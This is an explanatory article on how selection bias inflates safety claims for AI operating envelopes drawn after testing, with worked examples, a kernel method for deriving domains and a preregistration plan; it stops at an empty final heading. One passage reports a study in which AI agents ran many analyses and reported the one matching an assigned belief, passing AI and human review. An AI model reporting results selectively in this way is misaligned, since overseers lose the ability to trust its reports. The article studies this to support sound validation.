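# Validating operating envelopes for AI deployment that were defined after seeing test results

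## What an operating envelope is and why it is often drawn after testing

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a developer or regulator has approved an AI system to work, including the places, inputs, users, tools and times. A driverless taxi may be approved only for certain city streets in dry weather, and a program that reads chest X-rays only for adults. Safety standards are written for developers who set these limits before testing, but in practice developers often set or change them after test results show where the system does badly. An envelope set or changed in this way is a post-hoc envelope, and the tests that shaped it tend to overstate how safe the system is inside it.

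Suppose a company tests a driverless shuttle on 1,200 trips, 300 in each of four conditions, and counts a failure whenever the safety driver has to brake. The shuttle fails on no trips in dry daylight, one on dry nights, five in wet daylight and 14 on wet nights. The company decides not to run the shuttle in the rain. It then tells the regulator that the shuttle failed once in 600 trips under its permitted conditions, and offers this as proof that those conditions are safe.

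The figure is correct, and staying out of the rain is sensible, but the company kept those 600 trips because they had gone well. Wet nights do look worse than the other conditions. The evidence against wet daylight is weaker. Five failures happened in wet daylight and one on a dry night, but if the two conditions were equally risky, six failures would still split at least that unevenly, in one direction or the other, about one time in five. So the trips the company kept may have gone better partly by luck. Had the five failures come on dry nights and the single one in wet daylight, the company might have banned night driving instead and reported the same figure, one failure in 600, for a different envelope.

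### Operational design domain, intended use and safety case

The operating envelope of an automated driving system is called its operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, the vocabulary standard of the engineering society SAE International, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces it. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system or one of its features. The ODD can include, among other things, limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* gives the example of cameras, which may work poorly in bright sunlight at a low angle, so the ODD should describe the lighting.

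NIST, the US standards agency, uses a similar term differently. Its "operating envelope specification", proposed in 2021, is a structured description of the driving environment that engineers can use to calculate how a vehicle will perform there. NIST treats the operational design domain (ODD) as a way for manufacturers to express design intent. An envelope drawn after testing fits that description poorly because it records where the system turned out to work.

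In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending ODDs beyond vehicles to AI systems in general, including the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Khlaaf argued that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties regardless of where it will operate. A general-purpose model with no defined envelope has too many possible applications, and so too many possible risks, for anyone to evaluate.

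Makers of medical devices state an intended use instead. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguish a device's general purpose from its "indications for use", which name the disease or condition and the patients. Together, these statements form the intended use, which defines the conditions a device is meant for, as an ODD does for a car. They also help determine what data the maker must submit.

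All of these statements feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, quoted in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), limits the claim of safety to "a given application in a given environment". The claim has to include the environment because nobody can argue that a thing is safe everywhere. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, invited readers to try this with a house brick. A brick is harmless in a wall but dangerous in many other places, and almost any system can be dangerous when someone uses it in a way its makers did not expect.

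Safety-case definitions for advanced AI keep this condition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) ties the argument to "a given operational context", and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ties it to a particular training or deployment context. Safety cases have also entered international regulation of driverless cars. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes them as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules also emphasized defining the ODD, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley,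 March 2026).

If the environment is part of the claim, moving the boundary changes the claim. Evidence gathered for "safe in all weathers" does not automatically carry over to "safe when dry", or the reverse.

### The order in the standards and the order in practice

The engineering literature mostly assumes that the envelope is defined first. For example, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a process for developing a system that distinguishes drones from birds and other objects in the sky, which starts by defining the operational design domain (ODD). Domain experts supply scenarios meant to span everything the system must cope with, down to the type of drone and the position of the sun. Data collection comes next, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls for a well-defined and validated ODD from which developers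 then sample their data. Testing comes last. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the first requirement for the test cases is that they cover all the essential scenarios in the original design.

A project should develop its safety case alongside the system. Under the Ministry of Defence procedure in ASEMS, work on the safety case starts at the concept stage, when the project sets its requirements. Kelly warned against leaving it to the end of development.

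A bad result inside the boundary counts against the system if the boundary was set before testing, but a developer who draws it afterwards can exclude the conditions that produced the bad result, so that it no longer counts.

Even guidance that defines the envelope before testing allows developers to narrow it afterwards. Hawkins asks developers to define the operating conditions explicitly, then show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and reaches a safe state if that happens. If developers cannot show enough assurance within those conditions, "further restrictions may need to be defined". Hawkins does not say whether the tests that prompted a restriction may also serve as evidence for the narrower envelope, and a team under pressure to ship will probably assume that they may.

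### Why developers draw the line late

One good reason to draw an envelope after testing is that the weaknesses of a system that learns from examples are hard to predict. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, points out that engineers mostly use machine learning where nobody can fully specify the operating domain. If they could write down every condition and the right response to it, they would have less need of a learned model, so it is a little odd to expect a complete list of conditions from them before they start. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) also acknowledges that the ODD of a system with learning elements may be hard to determine precisely upfront.

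Much of the difficulty in defining an envelope before testing comes from combinations of conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that the range of a single parameter can be quite evident, while the links between parameters are sometimes almost impossible to define beforehand, as when an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility together. They propose a method that derives the whole ODD from data already collected. Another difficulty is that people write envelopes in words such as "rain" and "night", but a vision model responds to patterns in pixels, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* warns that the boundaries of the two do not always match. The shuttle's real weakness might be headlights reflected in standing water, which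 "rain" captures only roughly. Often only testing can reveal such a weakness.

The other good reason to draw an envelope after testing is that excluding conditions known to cause failures reduces risk. If the shuttle needs rescuing on 14 wet-night trips in 300, keeping it in the depot on wet nights prevents those failures. If developers were forbidden to narrow an envelope after testing, they would have to run the shuttle in conditions they know to be dangerous or abandon it.

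The reduction is real only if the exclusion holds in use. ASEMS lists questions for systems that go ahead with limitations, and they also apply to a post-hoc envelope: how will the people who need to know learn of the limits, how will anyone enforce them, and do the limits create hazards of their own? For example, a shuttle that stops when rain begins stays within its envelope but leaves its passengers in the road.

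In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize the safety cases that researchers have so far sketched for the most capable AI systems. In their view, these cases justify a system after development, on the ground that the developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. They are not writing about envelopes, but their argument also weakens the case for a boundary based only on failure counts. If developers exclude low sun because glare blinds the cameras, they have a reason to expect that failure outside the boundary and not inside it. They have much less reason to expect this if they exclude wet daylight because it had five failures. The objection does not rule out envelopes drawn after testing, because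 developers often find the engineering reason only when a test prompts them to look for it.

### Selection data and validation data

It is therefore acceptable to choose an envelope from data, but not to use the same data as evidence for the envelope without correcting for the selection. Selection data are the results a developer used to choose the envelope. Validation data are results that played no part in that choice and that the developer uses to test the envelope. In the shuttle example, the company has no validation data yet. All 1,200 trips are selection data, including the 600 it kept, because it looked at all four conditions before deciding which to drop.

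Machine learning has a similar rule that a developer must not measure a model's performance on the examples used to train it. Petrick and colleagues warn that breaking this rule gives optimistically biased estimates and potentially unacceptable performance in real use. Their examples include subtler violations that are easy to make, such as putting one image of a patient in the training set and another in the test set. The two images are not independent, so this leaks information between the sets.

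An envelope can break the rule even when the developer has kept training and test data strictly apart. The shuttle's software never learned from the 1,200 trips, so they may have been a valid test of the software. But the company used those trips to choose the permitted conditions, which means the boundary was fitted to them and they can't also serve as a valid test of it. Teams that would never test on their training set can miss this because drawing a line around the good results does not feel like training.

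### Failure rate, sample and upper confidence bound

How much a set of validation data can prove is a statistical question. The failure rate is the share of trips on which the shuttle would fail over a very long run in given conditions. The company can't observe this rate directly, so it has to infer it from a limited sample of trips.

The shuttle made 300 trips in dry daylight without a failure. We assume for now that the company had planned to permit only dry daylight, whatever the results. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. To find a plausible upper limit, we can calculate the chance of 300 trips without a failure at different true rates. At a true rate of 0.5%, each trip has a 99.5% chance of success, so the chance that all 300 succeed is 0.995^300, or about 22%. That chance falls to 4.9% at a true rate of 1% and about 0.2% at a true rate of 2%. It is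 5% at a true rate of about 0.99%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The method used to calculate this bound gives a value below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests.

The ceiling falls as the number of trips grows. With no failures, it is roughly three divided by the number of trips, or about 0.1% after 3,000 trips. With one failure in 600 trips, it is just under 0.8%, so the company in the example might write "below 0.8%, with 95% confidence".

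The 95% refers to the method's interval coverage, which is how often its bound or interval contains the true value, and not to the probability that this particular shuttle is safe. Suppose a shuttle's true failure rate is exactly 1% and the 300-trip test is repeated many times. In 4.9% of the repetitions, the shuttle has no failures and the bound is 0.99%, just under the true rate. In the others, it has at least one failure and the bound is 1.6% or more. The interval coverage is therefore 95.1%, which meets the stated 95%.

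That figure assumes that the trips are independent of one another and typical of the trips the shuttle will make in service. 300 circuits of the same block in one quiet week are much weaker evidence than 300 trips across a city and a year. The figure also assumes that the company decided which trips count before it knew the results. Suppose it instead tests ten conditions for 300 trips each, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and permits only one that had no failures. There is about a 40% chance that it finds such a condition and therefore reports a bound that is too low. A reviewer who sees only the 300 trips without failures cannot tell whether the company chose the condition before or after testing, so the company has to disclose the other nine conditions as well.

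## How much choosing the best conditions flatters the result

The overstatement can be large or close to zero, depending mainly on whether the conditions really differ. Suppose a company tests a delivery robot in 20 districts of a city, with 100 runs in each. The robot's true failure rate is 5% in every district, but the company doesn't know this. It then permits the robot only in districts where it failed at most three times.

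Suppose a company tests a robot on 100 runs in each of 20 districts, the true failure rate is 5% in every district, and the company keeps only the districts with three or fewer failures. Each district should have about five failures, but a district has about a 26% chance of having three or fewer, so the company keeps about five of the 20. In those five, the robot failed on about 2.4% of runs, because the company dropped every district with more failures. Its true failure rate there is still 5%, so the results make it look about twice as safe as it is.

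The company then pools the results from the five districts, about 12 failures in 500 runs, and calculates a 95% upper confidence bound as if it had picked the districts beforehand. This naive bound is about 3.9%, below the true rate of 5%. If the company really had picked the districts beforehand, it would see 12 or fewer failures in only about one test in 400, but its selection rule makes such a result common. If it repeated the exercise many times, picking districts afresh each time, the naive bound would fall below the true rate in about 93% of the repetitions, whereas a valid 95% bound would do so in at most 5%.

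The restriction also achieved nothing, because the robot is no safer inside the envelope than in the three quarters of the city the company gave up. If demand is equal everywhere, about a quarter of use falls inside the envelope.

Now suppose the robot fails on 1% of runs in ten districts and on 9% in the other ten, where the kerbs are steep. The average is still 5%, and the company applies the same rule. A 1% district passes about 98% of the time and a 9% district less than 2% of the time, so the company keeps almost exactly the ten good districts. The measured failure rate in the districts it keeps is about 0.97%, and the true rate is about 1.14%. The true rate is above 1% because, about one time in six, at least one 9% district also passes.

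| | Uniform city | Divided city |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rates | 5% in all 20 districts | 1% in ten, 9% in ten |
| Districts kept | about 5 | about 10 |
| Failure rate shown in kept districts | 2.4% | 0.97% |
| True failure rate in kept districts | 5% | 1.14% |
| Naive 95% upper bound | about 3.9% | about 1.7% |

The company cannot see the true rates, but it can get a good idea of which city it is in from the spread of the 20 counts. In the uniform city, the counts range from about one to nine or ten, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is what chance alone produces around an average of five. In the divided city, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and the counts cluster near one and nine. A reviewer needs all 20 counts to make this comparison.

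### Regression to the mean

If the company in the uniform city makes another 500 runs in its five permitted districts, it should expect about 25 failures, up from 12 the first time, even though neither the robot nor the streets have changed. This is regression to the mean. When people pick cases for their extreme results, the next results from those cases tend to be closer to the average. Each district's count depends partly on its true failure rate and partly on luck. The company picked districts with low counts, which had been lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next test. The same thing happens to patient subgroups that do well in one drug trial and disappoint in the next.

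Simon and Simon (2013) write in *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* that the largest of many sample averages probably comes from a large true average but "also got lucky". They define selection bias as the expected difference between the selected estimate and the true value it estimates. This difference is 2.6 percentage points in the uniform city and less than 0.2 in the divided city.

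In the uniform city, the 15 districts the company dropped would also regress toward the mean, from about 5.9% failures in the first test to about 5% in a new one. If the company updated its software between the two tests, it might credit the update with the improvement.

The company may still have made a good choice. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), someone who takes the option with the best estimate may be deciding well, but will overestimate what the decision is worth. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, shows that the same overvaluation occurs whenever someone accepts an option because its estimate passes a threshold, as the robot company did with its limit of three failures.

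### What makes the bias large or small

The bias from choosing the best condition shrinks when the conditions really differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives figures for a choice between three options whose estimates all contain random error. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of that error. The shortfall is 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 if they are two apart and 0.07 if they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of one because of a simulation mistake, so the bias fades more slowly than first reported. For a district with 100 runs and a failure rate near 5%, one standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, so districts would have to differ by six or seven points before the bias nearly disappeared.

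More runs in each condition reduce the role of luck. If the company in the uniform city keeps only the best five districts, they show about 2.5% failures on average with 100 runs per district and about 4.2% with 1,000, compared with a true rate of 5%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise finds that in randomized experiments the bias is largest when samples are small, outcomes are noisy and options are nearly tied. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) makes a related point about choosing between machine-learning models. A criterion that is right on average can still mislead if it varies a lot from sample to sample, because the selection then fits the noise.

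The number of candidates matters most when the developer picks a single winner. If every district has a true failure rate of 5% and is tested with 100 runs, the best of five districts shows about 2.6% failures, the best of 20 about 1.4% and the best of 100 about 0.6%. Under the three-failure rule, extra candidates barely change the observed rate, but they make the company more confident in it. With 200 such districts, the company would keep about 52, and these would still show about 2.4% failures. Pooling their more than 5,000 runs would lower the naive upper bound to about 2.7%, well below the true rate of 5%.

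Finally, the more freely a company can shape the boundary, the more it can overstate the result. A company that can accept or reject each of 20 districts separately has over a million possible envelopes. If it could only choose between the northern ten and the southern ten, the better half of the uniform city would show about 4.6%, only a mild overstatement. A company that drops every condition in which it saw a failure will always report a perfect record, whatever the true rate.

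Some methods allow very flexible boundaries. Christensen and colleagues' method for deriving an ODD from data uses mathematical functions anchored on individual recorded samples. If a developer first chose the samples by how well the system had performed on them, the boundary could closely fit those where it had done well by chance.

Even a single numerical limit can look good by luck if someone tries every possible value and picks the best. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, criticized cancer researchers for doing this with tumour markers. They used each observed value of a marker as the dividing line between high and low, compared the survival of the two groups, and reported the line with the smallest P-value. A P-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the marker made no difference. A brain tumour study, *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*,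 applied such a search to three groups of patients to show its effects. In one group, the best line gave a P-value of 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after a correction for the search. The best line fell at the 25th percentile in one group, near the median in another and at the 67th percentile in the third, and in one group the apparent effect was in the opposite direction. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, fixing the line at the median beforehand avoids this bias.

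### Choices that nobody declares

The robot company chose its limit of three failures openly, but most teams make many more choices without noticing. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers usually run one reasonable analysis, but would have run a different and equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. They argue that researchers rarely go "fishing", or run many analyses and report the best.

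Gelman and Loken give the example of a study reporting that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers combined the two colours, though a pattern in pink alone would have suited their theory just as well. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility, while a similar study in the same journal that year used days 7 to 14. Gelman and Loken accept that the researchers weren't trying different analyses until they found a significant result. Each choice looked to the researchers like the only sensible one given their data.

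Analyses that nobody ran still count against a result, because a 95% bound has to hold in at least 95% of repeated tests, and in other repetitions the team would have made other choices. A developer could reply that the purpose of testing is to let the results determine the envelope. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this reply, but they point out that anyone who gives it can no longer use the P-value as evidence. Similarly, the robot company can still use its envelope, but it can't present the 3.9% figure as evidence.

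Excluding a single failed run can change whether a district passes. Suppose engineers in the uniform city re-examine every district with exactly four failures and find a reason to exclude one failure in each, such as a loose wheel or a badly packed parcel. Those districts now pass, so the company keeps nearly nine districts instead of five. Its naive bound falls slightly, to about 3.7%, because it has more runs to pool. Each exclusion may be justified, but together they flatter the result because nobody looked for similar faults in the districts that had already passed or among the runs that succeeded.

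The definition of a failure is at least as flexible. If the company counts a failure only when the robot fails twice in a row, and the attempts are independent, a 5% failure rate becomes 0.25%. Automatic scoring can hide such a definition in code. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a case where the prompts asked a language model to put its answer on a separate line, but the scoring program took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. The program therefore penalized models that gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong. On one test this produced a spurious difference of 29.8 percentage points, which the researchers at first believed and wrote up. If another language model does the scoring, the company also chooses that model and its prompt. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) warns that these choices can change an estimate's size, statistical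 significance and even sign.

A team can also flatter its result through how it groups the test conditions. It can count dusk as day or as night, or merge a district that narrowly failed with a neighbouring one that did better. It may also have tested several software versions and drawn the envelope around the one that did best. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists dozens of such choices for experiments on language models, including prompt wording, retries, the handling of refusals and the choice of tasks.

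To show how much researchers' choices can together change a result, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull a later estimate towards it. Nine models, three system prompts and several variations in the questions and analysis gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could have reported consistent anchoring across three models, which would have seemed to confirm the result. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration, not as a finding about anchoring.

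This kind of search used to take time and leave traces. With an AI assistant, a new analysis takes seconds, and *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that the assistant leaves no audit trail unless the analyst builds one.

### Three faults that look alike

Suppose the robot failed 1% of the time in its permitted conditions during testing and 5% of the time in its first months of service. Selection bias could explain the difference if the true rate was 5% all along and the tests produced fewer failures by chance. Distribution shift could also explain it, meaning that the conditions or cases met in use differed from those tested. For example, the company may have tested in summer, when the 1% rate was accurate, and launched in winter.

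Even if both the test and the boundary were sound, the robot may be unable to recognise the boundary in operation. Suppose the envelope excludes crowded pavements, where the robot fails on 9% of runs, and admits quiet ones, where it fails on 1%. If the two are equally common and the robot misclassifies one crowded pavement in ten as quiet, its failure rate in service will be about 1.7%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that such mistakes are likely because the system works with a learned approximation of its operating domain, and missing or erroneous data leave regions where the approximation and the real domain disagree. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* therefore requires the surrounding system to ensure that the learned component receives only inputs from within the domain.

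Fresh data always helps with selection bias, because new runs do not repeat the luck of the old ones. Whether it exposes the other two faults depends on how the data is collected. To expose distribution shift, the company has to collect runs under the conditions of real service, because new summer runs will not reveal a winter problem. To expose an unrecognisable boundary, the company has to let the robot decide whether it is inside the envelope. If staff sort the pavements into quiet and crowded by hand, the robot can pass the test and still leave the envelope in service.

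Setting aside part of the existing data protects less than it seems to. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst splits the data properly and has a model that is accurate across the range of past treatments, yet none of the promised benefit is real. The model is badly wrong about the one treatment it recommends, and acting on the recommendation gives every future case that treatment. An envelope can cause a milder shift of the same kind. If the robot delivers only on quiet streets, customers may walk there to collect their parcels and make those streets busy.

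When a fresh test goes badly, the company can narrow down the cause by repeating the original test under the original conditions. If the failure rate is high there too, the first result was probably luck. If it is still 1%, the company should look for differences between testing and service, and check the logs for runs outside the envelope.

### Signs of a post-hoc envelope

When a safety case gives no date for the boundary, several signs suggest that the test results came first:

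- No dated document describes the envelope before the tests, or earlier documents describe a wider one.
- The test plan, the budget or the numbering of the runs implies testing in conditions that the safety case never mentions.
- The exclusions follow the failures and not any physical cause. An envelope that permits light rain and heavy rain but not moderate rain needs a very good explanation.
- The limits are oddly exact. A commentary on a study of infections around surgery, *Prognostic nutritional index and inflammatory indices as predictors of perioperative infection*, questions limits such as 3.43 and 1141 on indices calculated from blood tests, because the researchers derived and tested them in the same patients. It also cautions that the underlying effects may be real.
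- Every permitted condition did well. If the company had picked five districts beforehand and their true failure rate really was 2.4%, at least one would have had four or more failures about 70% of the time.
- The rules for counting runs vary from one condition to another, or the developer has pooled results from several software versions. In one of the samples in the clothing study, Gelman and Loken found that 9 of the 24 women did not meet the study's own criteria for inclusion.
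- The boundary moves from site to site, with a new explanation each time. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection*, note that when small studies of a diagnostic test arrive at unusual cutoffs, researchers sometimes argue that their patients need a different one. Chance can produce the same variation.

A careful report may show none of these signs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and questions but opposite beliefs about the answer, without asking for any particular result. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round, but their final reports differed systematically in the direction of their assigned beliefs and often reached opposite conclusions. An AI reviewer still passed 137 of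 the 160 reports as free of major errors. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of the panel passed the report in 31 cases. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper gives, and each analysis was defensible on its own, so they would have needed to see the agent's other 99 analyses to detect the selection.

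## Fixing the envelope and registering the test

A reviewer does not need to see every analysis behind an envelope if the developer fixes the envelope and then tests it on new data, because chance patterns in the old data won't carry over to the new data. The new test is fair only if the envelope stays the same and nobody can choose afterwards which results count. The developer therefore has to describe the envelope precisely enough for a test to prove it wrong, and record a plan for the test before seeing the new results.

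### Deriving an envelope from data

A developer can draw an envelope by hand, as the robot company did when it dropped districts, or let an algorithm draw it. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, developed an algorithm that builds an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded operating conditions. Each record is a point in a space with one dimension for each variable, such as altitude or speed. The developer labels some records as inside the ODD and others as outside, and the procedure then runs as follows:

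1. The developer sets aside some of the inside records for step 5 and merges near-duplicates among the rest, so that many hours spent in one condition do not distort the region.
2. The algorithm centres a kernel on each remaining inside record. A kernel is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Kernels are wide where records lie close together and narrow around isolated ones.
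3. For any new condition, the algorithm combines the kernels into a single score between 0 and 1. If the kernels have values a₁ to aₙ at that point, the score is 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ). Two kernels with a value of 0.5 each give a score of 0.75.
4. The algorithm checks the score at every outside record. If a score exceeds a low ceiling, such as 0.01, it narrows the kernel that contributes most and checks again, until every outside record is below the ceiling.
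5. The set-aside records determine the threshold for membership. The developer decides what share of valid conditions the envelope may wrongly exclude, say 10%. With 999 set-aside records, the threshold is then the 100th lowest score among them, and a new record of the same kind has at most a 10% chance of scoring below it.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on the vertical and horizontal parts of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal. Earlier research had defined the ODD of each part, so they could check the algorithm's answer on a million sample conditions. At every threshold, more than 99% of the conditions the algorithm admitted were inside the ODD. With the 10% setting, however, it admitted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal, because the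 recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD.

A simpler method is to take the convex hull of the records, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. To compare the two methods, the researchers marked out a region for the vertical system to exclude, in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of test points from this region. The kernel method admitted 4.2% when given only the inside records and 0.55% when also given the outside ones.

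The kernel method needs held-out records to set its threshold. In an artificial domain with five variables and few records, it admitted 86% of the outside points when the researchers fixed the threshold at 0.5. When they set the threshold on held-out records instead, it excluded at least 93% of outside points in all three domains they tested, including this one.

Even a region that passes all these checks "reflects where operational data are dense, not which operating conditions are safe", as Christensen and colleagues put it. The algorithm will include a dangerous condition if aircraft often flew in it and nobody labelled it as outside, and it will leave out safe conditions that nobody recorded. The 10% setting limits how often the envelope excludes valid conditions, but it does not limit how often the system fails inside the envelope. A developer can't fix this by labelling every failed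 run as outside, because the record inside would then be perfect by definition.

A good description of the recorded conditions may also miss what matters to a learned component. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that because a neural network works on arrays of numbers, the domain it can handle differs from the one people describe. One of their examples is an image recognition program that mistook street art on a building for a bus, an error no one would have expected from a list of road types and weather conditions. Another is the automated test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and losing track of the person's path.

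Ryan and McDermid think that tightening the written description or adding training data will at best close a few more gaps, and may create false confidence. They would prefer engineers to probe the model to find its real domain and then monitor for situations outside it, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Even if this proves impractical, a developer should not assume that fog and rain are the model's limits just because people have trouble seeing through them. Retraining can also move the real boundary without changing the written one, so a developer who freezes an envelope must also freeze the software.

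### Turning the region into a testable claim

In the divided city, the robot company's 2,000 runs produced a list of ten good districts. The list describes the envelope poorly because steep kerbs caused most of the failures, and kerbs vary within a district. The company should define the envelope by a variable that the robot can sense while it works, such as the height of the kerb ahead. Then both the robot and an inspector with a ruler can tell whether a street is inside the envelope.

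Each limit also needs a reason. Suppose engineers find in the workshop that the robot tips backwards on kerbs higher than 12 cm. This explains the failures the company has seen. It also implies, though the company has not yet checked, that the robot should tip on the few high kerbs in the good districts and cope with low kerbs in the bad ones. With enough maps, the company in the uniform city would probably also find something that its five lucky districts have in common, such as wider pavements, but the pattern would be unlikely to hold on new streets.

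The limit should leave a safety margin. If the robot's camera can misjudge a kerb's height by 2 cm, a limit of 12 cm will sometimes let it attempt a 14 cm kerb, so the company sets the limit at 10 cm. It has to choose the margin before the new test, because adjusting it afterwards would again fit the limit to the results.

The envelope's shape should also be simple. An envelope with one or two limits is easier to check than one with an exception for every difficult street, and harder to fit to chance results. By contrast, the kernel method's region for the vertical collision-avoidance system rests on more than 600,000 records, and no reviewer could read it. A developer can use such a region as a guide and draw simple limits inside it. This excludes some usable conditions, but limits drawn around the outside would include gaps where there are no data, as the convex hull did.

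The robot will sometimes meet a high kerb halfway through a delivery because of roadworks or an outdated map, so the envelope needs a rule for what the robot does when it leaves the envelope. The company's robot must stop without blocking the pavement, go back the way it came, and call an operator if it can't. In the kernel method, the score falls gradually near the boundary, and Christensen and colleagues suggest using this decline to trigger warnings before the system crosses the boundary.

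Finally, the company should state what share of use falls inside the envelope, because almost any system looks safe if its maker restricts it to a few easy jobs. The ten districts account for half of all orders. If a tenth of those orders involve a high kerb, which the envelope excludes, the share is 45%. The company should calculate the share from real orders, not from map area, since the excluded streets may be the busiest.

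### What the plan contains

A preregistration is a dated record, made before anyone sees the data, of what a developer will test, how, and what each result will lead to. A plan for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Envelope | Routes in the ten named districts with no kerb above 10 cm |
| Version | Software 4.2 on the current hardware, with no updates during the test |
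| History | 2,000 earlier runs, with the counts from all 20 districts and every kerb limit the company considered |
| Failure | The robot tips over, touches a person, blocks the pavement for more than a minute, needs help from its attendant, or tries a kerb above 10 cm |
| Sampling | A random draw from the orders that the robot itself accepts, over eight weeks, at all hours and in all weather |
| Sample size | 2,000 runs |
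| Exclusions | Only orders that the customer cancels before the robot leaves the depot |
| Stopping | After 2,000 runs; earlier only to declare a fail, at the 30th failure or after any injury |
| Pass mark | At most 29 failures, and the robot accepts at least 40% of all orders in the city |
| After a pass | Launch inside this envelope only |
| After a fail | No launch; any new envelope needs a new plan and new runs, and the failed test stays on record |

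With 29 failures in 2,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound is just under 2%. A robot with a true failure rate of 2% would pass this test about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass about 98% of the time. In the uniform city, the robot would fail about 100 runs in the five lucky districts and have practically no chance of passing.

The version of a language model accessed over the internet is harder to identify, because the provider may change the model's behaviour without changing its name. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to register the exact version and the date of access, along with the full text of the prompts. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a program compared the model's identifier with the registered one after every call and aborted the run if they differed.

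The definition of a failure has to specify who or what does the scoring. If a language model scores the answers, Vaccaro wants the plan to fix that model's version and prompt, and to state what happens when scorers disagree. The attendant scores the delivery robot, so the company should write down what counts as help.

Exclusions need the same care, since dropping a single failed run can bring a district inside the envelope. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a template for this for language models. The researcher defines an invalid answer, decides how to handle it (for example, rerun once with identical settings, then drop it), and sets the rate of invalid answers above which the whole model is unusable. The person who applies these rules should not know whether the run succeeded.

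Vaccaro asks for the history because readers should know if a researcher tried fifteen prompts before settling on one, even if the researcher did nothing wrong. For an envelope, the important part is the number of earlier validation tests. Luck in old runs can't affect new ones, but each new test is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a company keeps drawing new envelopes, all with a true failure rate of 2%, and gives each a fresh test like the robot's. Each has only a 4% chance of passing, but after ten attempts there is about a 35% chance that at least one has passed. A reviewer who sees only the successful test will be misled even though the company registered it properly, so the failed tests have to stay on record.

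The developer can still change a registered plan if it declares the change. Vaccaro's template also allows for stages if the original plan includes the rule for moving between them. For example, the robot company could write that it will extend the test by two weeks if the first 100 runs contain no wet days. It couldn't decide on the extension after seeing 31 failures.

### Who should hold the plan and the data

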